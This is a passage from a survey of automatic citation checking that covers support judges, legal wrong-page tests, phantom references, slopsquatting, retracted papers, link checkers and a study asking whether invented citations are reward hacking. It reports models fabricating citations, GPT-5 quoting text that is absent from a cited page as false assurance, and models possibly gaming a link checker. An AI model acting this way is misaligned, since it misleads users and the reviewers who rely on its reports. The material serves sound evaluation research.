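For paraphrases, the older automatic method is an *entailment classifier*, a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used one to compute citation recall and precision:

1. The program splits the answer into sentences. A sentence without a citation gets a recall of 0.
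2. For every other sentence, it joins the cited passages together and asks the classifier whether they imply the sentence. The answer is 1 or 0.
3. If the answer is 1, it tests each citation. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage does not imply the sentence alone and the other passages still imply it without that one.

Page A alone does not support the second sentence about Harrison, but neither does page B without A, so A counts as relevant. The classifier's verdicts matched human labels 85.1 percent of the time for recall and 77.6 percent for precision.

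The method gives no credit for partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes two further problems. The joined passages can exceed the classifier's input limit, so the program may cut off the evidence. And if one source supports a whole sentence and a second supports half of it, the second counts as irrelevant, even though citing it was reasonable.

In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers and early chat models on examples from seven datasets, half supported and half not. Even a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the task reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of only about 80 percent, where guessing would give about 50. They also examined more than 300 errors made by GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. In over 66 percent, the model had overlooked a detail or failed to draw an inference. In 26.8 percent, the annotators had seen the whole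 web page but the model was given only an extract. These models are long out of date, but newer judges still fail for both reasons.

### Judges that search the whole paper

*SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a checker that compares a claim with the full text of the cited paper. The checker first removes any attribution, such as "Smith et al. (2020) found that", from the claim. It splits the paper into overlapping pieces of 512 characters, then selects the 15 closest to the claim in meaning and the 15 that best match its words. A ranking model keeps the best three. A language model uses these three to label the claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, and gives reasons for the label.

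The model that makes the decision therefore receives at most 1,536 characters of the paper, or roughly 250 words. If an important qualification is in the fourth-best piece, the model is not given it.

Haan's two best versions chose the right label for about 66 percent of 112 test citations. Haan also reports a weighted accuracy of about 84 percent, which gives partial credit for near misses. That measure is generous, because a program that labelled everything "partially supported" would get 67 percent credit for each citation that was actually supported or unsupported. GPT-4.1, not people, provided the correct labels, so the results show how well smaller models imitate GPT-4.1.

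Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight newer judges against human-reviewed labels. They used a long report on 25 topics and deliberately introduced errors into about 60 percent of its claims. One altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The judge has to decide first whether the source is relevant and then whether it supports the claim. The textbook is relevant, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

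Of the report's 624 citations, 98.4 percent had working links, but only 18.4 percent supported their claims. Eight models judged which citations did, with F1 scores ranging from 65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 75 for Claude Opus 4.6. A judge that accepted every citation would have scored 31. The differences between the eight judges were too small to be statistically reliable, and expensive models did not clearly do better than cheaper ones.

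Six models drafted the labels. They disagreed about support in 115 cases, which the human reviewer settled, and no model agreed with the reviewer in more than 67 percent of these. Two of the six were also among the eight judges, so those two judges' scores may be slightly too high.

### The right case and the wrong page

Legal citations allow a harder test because many name the exact page that is supposed to support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) uses about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and several hundred from briefs, which are lawyers' written arguments. All of them cite a case as direct support for a legal rule.

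Verma then made wrong citations by replacing the cited case with an unrelated one, by replacing it (for opinions) with another case cited earlier in the same document, or by changing only the page number. The page-number errors were the hardest. A model received the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited decision, or just the cited page if the citation named one. It had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

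All 14 model configurations caught at least 93 percent of the unrelated cases. These are the other results for eight of them, in percent:

| Model | Related case caught (opinions) | Wrong page caught (opinions) | Valid citations flagged (opinions) | Wrong page caught (briefs) | Valid citations flagged (briefs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
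| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 58.3 | 11.9 | 82.7 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions, but it also flagged over a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely flagged a valid citation but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages. The results for briefs are less certain, since at most 145 of their citations included a page number.

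Some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim, which would make the models look worse than they are. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample without seeing the intended answers, and their labels matched those answers 88 percent of the time for opinions and 84 percent for briefs.

In one example, an opinion cites a ruling about a Trump casino for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". Those words are on page 364 of the ruling. Verma changed the page number in the citation to 371, where the ruling discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence, supposedly from page 371, that isn't on that page. It may have memorized the wording from elsewhere in the ruling, since well-known decisions are probably in its training data. A lawyer who read only the model's explanation would have had no reason to doubt it. GPT-5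 gave this kind of false assurance in about two-thirds of the cases it missed.

Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted one of these, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92 percent of the time. A text search would have caught those errors, so it makes sense to run the search first and use a model only for what the search can't decide.

Verma instead tried a stricter prompt, which told the model to look for quoted words and not to accept a page merely for being on the right topic. In opinions, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages but also flagged 1 to 25 points more of the valid citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models reject more citations without making them better at telling wrong pages from right ones. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms rose by more than its catches, but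 not Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 points more of the wrong pages and flagged only one point more of the valid citations.

Even so, the flags need checking. Suppose 8 of 100 page citations are wrong, the rate of major quotation errors in medical articles. With the stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about four of them and flag five valid citations. GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch six and flag 18 valid ones.

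Verma also replaced cited cases with cases that they criticise or *distinguish*. A court distinguishes an earlier case by explaining why it doesn't apply. The models caught 68 to 100 percent of these substitutions, compared with 37 to 61 percent of wrong pages in opinions, although Verma suggests that the substitutions may be harder to detect. Each set had fewer than 40 examples, so the comparison is rough.

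### Why verdicts differ

Automatic verifiers can give very different verdicts on the same citations. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five verifiers on the same scientific answers. The share of citations classed as unsupported ranged from about 3 to 18 percent, depending only on the verifier. Agreement between pairs of verifiers on whether to flag a citation was at most 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

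They also tested the verifiers on 208 claims that people had labelled. AttrScore, a small specialised model, accepted 90 percent of the supported claims but rejected only 54 percent of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46 percent of the supported claims but rejected 92 percent of the unsupported ones. If GPT-4o had rejected citations at these rates in the scientific answers, it would have flagged more than half of them, but no verifier flagged more than about 18 percent. As with the citation checkers that Shi and colleagues tested, error rates on one set of examples do not reliably predict error rates on another.

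Much of the disagreement is about partial support. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic. The cited source covers only the hub, and the model supplied the rest from memory, so a strict judge rejects the sentence while a lenient one accepts it. Removing the citation would leave even the part about the hub without a source. Under *MedCite*'s (2025) rule for claims more specific than their source, annotators could count the support as partial if an article was about a class of treatments and the claim named one treatment in that class.

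Claims that combine several sources are similarly hard to check. Haan's system rates each source separately, so when two papers each establish half of a claim, it rates both as partial support, even if together they prove the claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang avoided this by also asking annotators whether all the cited pages together supported the claim.

Sometimes the judge doesn't have the full text of the source. If a paper is behind a paywall, SemanticCite uses the abstract instead, and Haan regards missing full texts as the main obstacle to better accuracy. A claim that the abstract doesn't settle should count as "not checked" rather than "unsupported".

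People and models also apply different standards. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with a model judge on 69 percent of verdicts about full support and 75 percent of those about single citations. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim as fully supported and the researchers, who were instructed to require support for every aspect of a claim, did not. In Jeong's biomedical audit, the human reader was more lenient than the model, so developers can't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment.

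In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal reports, chance-corrected agreement between a model's labels and an expert's was much higher, at 0.82. That average includes the easier verdicts on whether the cited source exists.

### Database constraints for model output

Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, propose building checks of this kind into databases that use language models. Their example is a query over hospital records. A model extracts each patient's test results and medical history, summarises the history and selects the patients who probably have sepsis. The user declares constraints on the model's output, much as a designer declares a foreign key:

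| Constraint | Example | How the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A date of birth has the form YYYY-MM-DD | Exactly |
| Inclusion or exclusion of set words | A summary contains no word from a banned list | Exactly |
| Inclusion or exclusion of a topic | A summary leaves out test results | By a model's judgement |
| Grounding of extracted text | The extracted test results appear word for word in the record | Exactly |
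| Grounding of a summary | The summary is consistent with the record | By a model's judgement |
| Soundness | The reasoning behind a sepsis prediction is valid | By a model's judgement |
| Relevance | The extracted history is medical, not social | By a model's judgement |
| Assertion | Every link in a report leads to a valid website | Depends on the condition |

If the output breaks a constraint, the system can prompt the model again, up to a set number of times. If the output still fails, the system cancels the query, drops the record or keeps the output with a warning, depending on the user's choice. A database that enforces a foreign key never allows the last option.

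Lee and colleagues credit the exact checks with 100 percent precision and recall. Those figures apply to the condition as written, which may not be quite what the user meant. For example, their date pattern accepts 31 February. Text that appears word for word in the record may still come from the wrong part of it, and only the relevance constraint, which relies on a model, would detect this.

For the constraints that need judgement, the system must estimate precision and recall from human-labelled examples. These estimates can become outdated when the data or an earlier step in the query changes. Lee and colleagues present a design but don't report how well these checks work in practice.

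Goo and colleagues show how to get a guarantee from an imperfect judge, though only a statistical one. The judge gives each citation a score for how likely the source is to support the claim. People label a sample of citations, and the program sorts the scores of the n unsupported ones from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of unsupported citations, it flags every new citation whose score is no higher than the one in position

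k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If people have found 99 unsupported citations and α is 10 percent, k is 90, so the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that the program flags it is at least 90 percent.

For a 95 percent guarantee, the sample needs at least 19 unsupported citations, because with fewer the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores. If 8 percent of citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 240 citations to find 19. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and a weak judge may reach 95 percent only by flagging most of the valid citations too.

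It holds only if the new citations resemble the labelled ones. If the unsupported examples in the sample all cite unrelated cases, their scores will be low, so the threshold will be low too. Citations to the right case but the wrong page would tend to score higher, and many would therefore pass.

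## Can a claim be false when its source exists and supports it?

A model can cite a real paper, report it accurately and still be wrong, because the paper was mistaken or somebody has since corrected it. A checker can also pass a source that doesn't exist, if the register has an entry for it. Comparing the citation with the register and the claim with the text reveals neither problem. Finding them requires other information, such as how the entry got into the register or what has happened to the source since publication.

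### Phantom works with index entries

To show authors how to format references, the publisher Elsevier used to give the example of "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton (2000), an article that does not exist. Harzing and Kroonenberg found 398 records citing it in Web of Science, a major citation index (*The mystery of the phantom reference*, 2017). By 2019 there were more than 500 (*The phantom reference strikes again*, 2019).

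Nearly 90 percent of the citing papers came from conference proceedings. Conferences gave authors a template that ended with the example reference, and many authors probably forgot to delete it. But Harzing and Kroonenberg read 12 of the most-cited papers on the list, and eight of them cited the phantom reference to support a statement about an unrelated subject.

A more recent phantom is titled "Education governance and datafication". Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes finding it cited under his name in a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. A web search returned a second version with a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, and a different journal and year. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, investigated a phantom credited to the same pair, which is probably the same one and had 43 citations in Google Scholar.

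Google Scholar helps such phantom references spread. When it finds a reference that matches no document, it may create a record from the reference alone, marked as a citation. This is useful for real works that exist only in print. But it is as if the shop's database created a customer 7 when it received an order for one, so that every later order for that customer passed the check.

Tay suspects that several papers must cite a title before it gets a record, but one may be enough. In *Authorship and Involuntary Attribution*, Sandvik recalls finding an invented article attributed to her that Google Scholar listed as "cited by 1".

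These records can mislead software as well as people. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the phantom, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that had cited the phantom. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references that they can match to an indexed work, so they are safer registers for checking whether a paper exists.

### Accepting a title because other papers cite it

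Zhao and colleagues' audit of 111 million references ended with a Google Scholar search, in which a reference that matched no paper could still pass. Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that they accepted such a reference if Google Scholar had a citation record for it with at least three citations, or if a search for the quoted title returned at least three records.

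The rule allows real works that the databases lack to pass. Requiring three mentions makes an invented reference less likely to pass merely because Google Scholar has indexed the paper that contains it. But the rule works worst for the invented titles that are cited most often, because references to an invented title count as unmatched if two papers cite it but not if 40 do.

Subtracting the pre-2023 rate doesn't correct this, because it removes only errors that stay constant. Zhao and colleagues found that references with no underlying paper but with some trace in Google Scholar have become much more common since 2024. We can't tell from this how many invented references passed the rule, because the count also includes titles with only one or two mentions, which the audit rejected. The researchers knew the rule would make their total too low, and preferred that to counting real works as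 invented.

A checker could reject all citation-only records, but it would then flag more real works that exist only in print. Counting only citations from before ChatGPT would not be enough either, because the Van der Geer article already had hundreds of citations by 2017.

### Registering a name that a model invented

Most programs use *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes a program, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist.

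A package registry lists all of its packages, so a lookup shows whether a name exists today. But anyone with an email address can add a package, and nobody reviews a first upload. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and upload malicious code under it, which is called *slopsquatting*. The next time a model suggests the name, the existence check passes and the programmer installs the attacker's code.

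Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated an experiment by Spracklen and colleagues, who had collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models of 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, and 21.7 percent of those named by open models. Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and found these percentages of invented names:

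| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one that was still available could reach users of several companies' models.

These rates are about a fifth lower than the ones Churilov first published. For the earlier rates, Churilov used old package lists and counted some correct code as wrong because a package's name can differ from the name programs use to load it. For the corrected version, Churilov looked up every name in the live registries in November, and still counted a package as invented if it was created after the model wrote its name.

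If the check had ignored dates, some invented names would have passed, because by November people had registered 25 of the 2,282, or about 1.1 percent. At least one of the new packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of them, and some may be harmless reservations. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged as invented were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was "pil", which resembles the name of a popular image library that programmers install as "Pillow". A plain lookup would have passed all of these. The detector caught them using a classifier that also considers details such as a package's metadata, so some of the flags may be false alarms.

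A company can protect itself by keeping its own list of approved packages, because an attacker can add a name to PyPI but not to the company's list.

### How often models use retracted papers

Journals *retract* a paper when they withdraw it after publication, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. The paper normally stays online with a notice and its DOI still works, so a citation to it can pass the existence, identity and support checks.

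Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles, including the ten most cited. They asked each tool for an overview of the article's topic and a list of relevant papers. Microsoft Copilot presented the retracted article without a warning in two of the 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in eight. They also asked each tool to summarize the article and say whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. The three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't answer all five correctly for any article.

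Models do worse if they can't search. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Depending on the model, they answered that 82 to 88 percent had not been retracted. In about 49,000 answers about valid articles, they claimed a retraction only 55 times.

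Users don't usually ask whether an article has been retracted. In an earlier study, Thelwall's team had ChatGPT assess the quality of 217 retracted or disputed articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites another study, in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

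These researchers all started from articles they knew to be retracted or doubtful. Their results show that the tools often fail to warn users, but not how often a retracted paper appears in an ordinary answer. That rate is probably much lower, since few papers are retracted.

People cite retracted papers too. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) randomly sampled 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier and found that 53 percent had been cited a year or more after retraction.

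### Adding retraction data to the check

Chatbots are unreliable at identifying which papers in a list are retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a study of 21 chatbots in which the same prompt gave different results on different occasions. It is better to look up the retraction status in a database. Crossref distributes Retraction Watch's database of retractions, and OpenAlex marks retracted works in its own records, so once a checker has matched a citation to a record, it can read the retraction status from the same place.

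OpenAlex had marked 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's sample as retracted. Gracia drew the sample from Retraction Watch's database, so this shows that the two registers largely agree, not that either lists every retraction. The checker should store the date of the lookup and repeat the lookup later, because a journal may retract a paper after somebody has cited it.

A citation of a retracted paper isn't always a mistake, since an article about scientific fraud has to cite fraudulent papers. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for AI research systems that allows for this:

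R = 1 − (retracted works used as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

If one of 40 supporting citations is to a retracted paper and the system gives no warning, R is 0.975. Scores will be high on most topics, so the measure is informative mainly in fields with many retractions.

A retraction doesn't prove that a paper's findings are false. In Gracia's data, 11 percent of the notices listed plagiarism as a reason and 10 percent listed duplicate publication, and a copied result can be correct. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* tracks a 2012 *Nature* paper on how cells die. The *Nature* paper's authors and the journal withdrew it in 2014 after several groups could not reproduce the findings. Two later papers by other researchers suggest that the findings may have been right.

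A paper can be unsound even if it hasn't been retracted. A fraudulent study has no retraction notice until somebody detects the fraud and the journal acts. Tay points out that a paper written entirely by a machine can have a valid DOI. In 2024, words typical of language models appeared in the titles or abstracts of 15.8 percent of retracted papers and 8.1 percent of published ones, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025). But this association doesn't show that machine-written papers are less reliable, and many authors use a model only to improve their English.

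### Overruled cases and corrected laws

A legal source can become outdated after it is published. The US Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Court overruled it in 2024. A brief that cited *Chevron* as the current rule would have been correct in 2020 but wrong in 2025, although the text of the decision had not changed.

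Lawyers look up a case's later history in a *citator*, a service that lists the decisions citing a case and warns if one of them has overruled it. Westlaw and Lexis each have one. A checking program with access to a citator could add the warning to its report. Someone would still need to read the later decision, since a court may reject one part of a case and leave the rest in force.

There is little evidence on how often models cite overruled cases, but Gracia studied a similar problem in European Union law. The EU publishes corrections to its laws separately and leaves the original text online. For example, the French version of a 2002 directive on transport workers' hours originally required employers to keep records for at least one year, but the corrected version requires two.

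Gracia asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages, without giving them any documents. In 127 answers, the models clearly gave either the corrected or the uncorrected version, and 45 percent of those answers gave the uncorrected one. When the models saw both versions side by side, they chose the right one 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. But when each version came with its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99 percent of the time.

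This was an easy test because the label practically gave the answer, but the result suggests that a model can use information about a source's status if the software supplies it. Another AI model, Claude, graded the answers, and a law student reviewed only a few of them.

Figures go out of date, usually without a correction notice. For example, Crossref publishes a running count of its records. If a writer copies the number without the date, the sentence soon becomes false, but its source still supports it until Crossref updates the page.

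### Support and truth

Support is a relation between a claim and a source, while truth is a relation between a claim and the world. All four combinations are possible, as these examples show:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | George Harrison's first solo album came out in 1968, citing an encyclopedia | Employers must keep the records for only one year, citing the French directive as first published |
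| **The source does not support it** | A vaccine was about 91 percent effective, citing an eye study | The Taylor series is a finite sum, citing a calculus textbook |

Rashkin and colleagues test whether "According to P, s" holds, where P is the source and s is the claim. Even if it does, s follows only if P is right about s. A perfect support check can't show that P is right, just as, according to Date, a consistent database could still contain false data. The check can rule out that the model misreported the source, but the claim is then only as reliable as the source.

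Looking for more sources, the usual remedy, adds little if they all depend on the same one. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis and damages those muscles. Greenberg mapped all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this belief and the 675 citations between them. Together, these formed 220,553 chains of citations supporting the belief.

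A small number of citations can form a much larger number of chains because each paper cites several earlier ones. If every paper cited three earlier papers, 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ten-step chains would lead back from a single paper, and they could all end at the same few experiments.

Greenberg identified three distortions that gave the belief more authority than the evidence justified, and an automatic support check would have trouble with all of them:

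- *Citation bias* means that authors cited the papers that supported the belief and neglected those that weakened or refuted it. Every citation in such a paper may be accurate. The fault lies in the missing ones, and a program that checks the references in a paper doesn't look for references that should be there.
- *Amplification* means that papers without any data of their own repeated the belief. If a review article states the belief as fact, it supports a later sentence that does the same, so the citation passes.
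- *Invention* includes turning a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. If one paper suggests that amyloid may damage muscle and a second cites it as having shown this, a strict check should reject the second paper's citation. But a third paper that cites the second would pass.

Greenberg also found these distortions in research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, where applicants sometimes used them to justify their requests for money.

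Other fields have similar networks. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes one for an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The network is based on 51 follow-up studies, whose authors often cited one another. An article that questioned whether the operation works had only two citations.

A checker could deal with amplification and invention by following each citation chain back to its end. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* does this for two claims about irrigation, one about food and one about water. The network for the water claim alone has 2,926 documents. The researchers looked for chains that end in a document that makes the claim without citing anything, or in one that doesn't make the claim at all. A program would have to check support at every step, and errors would accumulate. If each check were right 90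 percent of the time and the errors were independent, the program would get all the steps of a five-step chain right only 59 percent of the time.

### Can readers find the error themselves?

One reply is that a checkable source is valuable even when it is wrong, because it lets a reader find the mistake. Kroonenberg tried to look up the Van der Geer article and discovered that it did not exist. Greenberg could trace the belief about amyloid only because the papers named their sources. If a model gives a false figure without a source, the reader cannot trace the error in this way.

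This is a good argument for requiring citations, but it assumes that readers follow them and that doing so leads to the correction. Hundreds of papers cited the Van der Geer article before anyone published an explanation. Gracia also points out that a reader who checks a model's answer against the original text of a corrected law will find the same error there. An employer who opened the French directive as first published would see "one year" and conclude that the model was right, and might then throw the records away a year too early.

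## What do models do when told or trained to pass the check?

A developer can have a model check its own links before it answers, or reward it during training for citing things that exist. Models with a link checker remove nearly all their broken links. It is much less clear whether the answers become better supported, because the main experiment on self-checking didn't compare the newly cited pages with the claims, and training methods that reward valid citations also reward other things.

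### Giving the model a link checker

Rao and colleagues, who had classed 3 to 13 percent of models' links as invented, also built a tool to fix the problem. It requests a link and returns one of four results: live (code 200), dead (a 404 error, with an archived copy), likely hallucinated (a 404 error and no copy) or unknown (anything else). They gave the tool to three models from 2025, along with web search, and asked each of them 435 questions written by experts. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could call the checker while they wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write its answer first and check it in a separate step, because Google's interface didn't allow both tools at once. These are the results, in percent:

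| Model | Broken links without the checker | Broken links in final answers with it | Unknown, among all links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 20.2 |

Some of the unknown links are dead, but the check doesn't count them as broken. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links from an earlier test in a real browser, 11 percent were dead. At the rates they found for each model, dead unknown links would make up about 2.2 percent of GPT-5.1's links, 1.4 percent of Gemini's and 1.7 percent of Claude's. That is more than the broken links left in the table. A model can also lower its broken-link count by replacing a flagged link with one that the checker can't open.

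The starting figures may also be too high. In the earlier test, which used the full set of questions, only 8.5 percent of GPT-5.1's links were broken, even though that test defined broken links more broadly. That test also took its links from each provider's search records, which can include pages the answer never cites. If the "before" links in the smaller experiment came from the same records, part of the drop comes from counting different sets of links.

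A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, did much worse in a preliminary run. It called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5 percent of links were not live. Ordinary code could have deleted those 48 links regardless of what the model did, just as a database rejects an invalid row.

### Four ways to get rid of a dead link

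Suppose a model writes that bus use in a city fell by 12 percent in 2019 and links to a page that doesn't exist. After the checker flags the link, the model can do any of the following:

| What the model does | Result of the link check | Does a source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the council report that gives the figure | Live | Yes |
| Links to the city's bus timetable | Live | No |
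| Deletes the link and keeps the claim | No link to check | No |
| Deletes the claim too | No link to check | There is no claim left to support |

All four remove a broken link, so the rates in the experiment can't distinguish them. Rao and colleagues did not measure support after the corrections. They report how many rounds of checking each model used (a median of two for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and four for Claude), but not how often it replaced a flagged link rather than deleting it. The results are therefore compatible with either a large improvement in support or none.

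### Asking for citations

A prompt can also demand citations without giving the model any way to check them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether models invent citations in this situation and whether training makes the problem worse. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. If human or automated graders prefer answers with sources but don't look the sources up, an invented citation scores as well as a real one.

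Naboulsi publicly registered the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting any answers. The 900 questions covered American federal case law, science and medicine. A third asked about well-known works and a third about obscure ones. The rest had no correct citation, because Naboulsi had made up their subjects and confirmed that no matching work existed.

Twelve models answered the questions without a search tool. They were four versions each of three open models, taken from successive stages of training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, usually by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then raising the probability of answers that a grader prefers. The study had four main predictions:

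| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training increases invention most for obscure works | Not supported |
| Asking for citations increases invention more in post-trained models than in base models | Supported |
| A simple classifier can detect invented citations from a model's internal activity | Not tested on the planned model |
| A judge that sees only surface features prefers post-trained models' answers | Supported |

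For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent after the last training stage. The share also rose for the other questions, though Naboulsi had predicted a steeper rise for obscure works. A model can't recall an obscure work any better than one that doesn't exist, so a difference between obscure and nonexistent works would have suggested that incentives, rather than ability, were the cause.

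Most of the increase had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples and no grader scores its answers. This counts against the idea that later rewards cause most of the invention, although whoever chose the examples may have preferred answers that looked well sourced.

The prompt had the clearest effect. When it asked for at least two academic citations, the share of post-trained models' answers with an invented citation rose from 34.2 to 73.7 percent. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources produced about 45 percent, so length explains only part of the rise. In the first three base models, asking for citations reduced the share from 9.0 to 0.8 percent, mainly because they rarely cited anything at all. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose share rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent, so the drop doesn't hold for all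 base models.

Part of the effect is arithmetic, because the study counts an answer as containing an invention if any of its citations is invented. If each citation independently had a 40 percent chance of being invented, an answer with one citation would have a 40 percent chance of containing an invention, and an answer with two would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.6²). When Naboulsi adjusted the fifteen-model analysis for the number of citations, the extra effect on post-trained models shrank from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no extra effect.

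Another prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. With that prompt, 32 percent of the models' answers contained a citation, compared with 68 percent when the models received only the question.

To test the last prediction, Naboulsi trained a small model to judge answers by features such as the number and format of their citations. It preferred the post-trained model's answer 86 percent of the time, but only 52 percent of the time when both answers had the same number of citations, so its preference depended mostly on the number of citations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of the judge's training examples came from post-trained models, which cite far more, and the judge may simply have learned to recognise their answers.

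Naboulsi had the resources to test the classifier only on a model with 8 billion parameters, instead of the planned 70 billion. A classifier trained on true and false statements was no better than chance at spotting invented citations, but one trained on citations ranked an invented citation above a real one 89 percent of the time.

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions more readily, and a model that tries to provide two citations but can't look any up will invent some, even if it was never rewarded for doing so. Separating the effect of instruction-following from the effect of reward would require changing the reward during training.

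### When the checking program was wrong

Naboulsi first checked whether the 40,840 citations existed with a program that searched four bibliographic databases and CourtListener, a collection of court decisions. On 50 citations from a pilot run, the program agreed with blind human labels only 46 percent of the time. Labeling all 50 as real would have been much more accurate, since 88 percent of them were. The program couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from its databases.

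Naboulsi therefore had a language model with web search re-examine every citation that the program had not confirmed. That raised agreement on the pilot sample to 96 percent. On a later sample of 150 citations, chosen to include more invented ones, weighted accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 55 percent for calling every citation real. Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels.

An early amendment to the registered plan let the study accept the program's "real" verdicts without further review, but required another amendment if more than 8 percent of them were wrong. In a blind check of 20 such verdicts, eight were wrong, so before the main analysis Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 citations that the program had passed. The judge reclassified 1,836 of them (27 percent) as fabricated. The program had thus made errors in both directions, and it missed fabricated citations most often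 for the prompt that asked for citations.

With the correction, asking for citations changed the rate of invention by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Without it, the difference was 33.5 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the correction. The exact rates are less certain, because about a fifth of the judge's "fabricated" verdicts in the hand-checked sample were wrong, and its verdicts shifted towards "fabricated" partway through the run for reasons Naboulsi could not establish.

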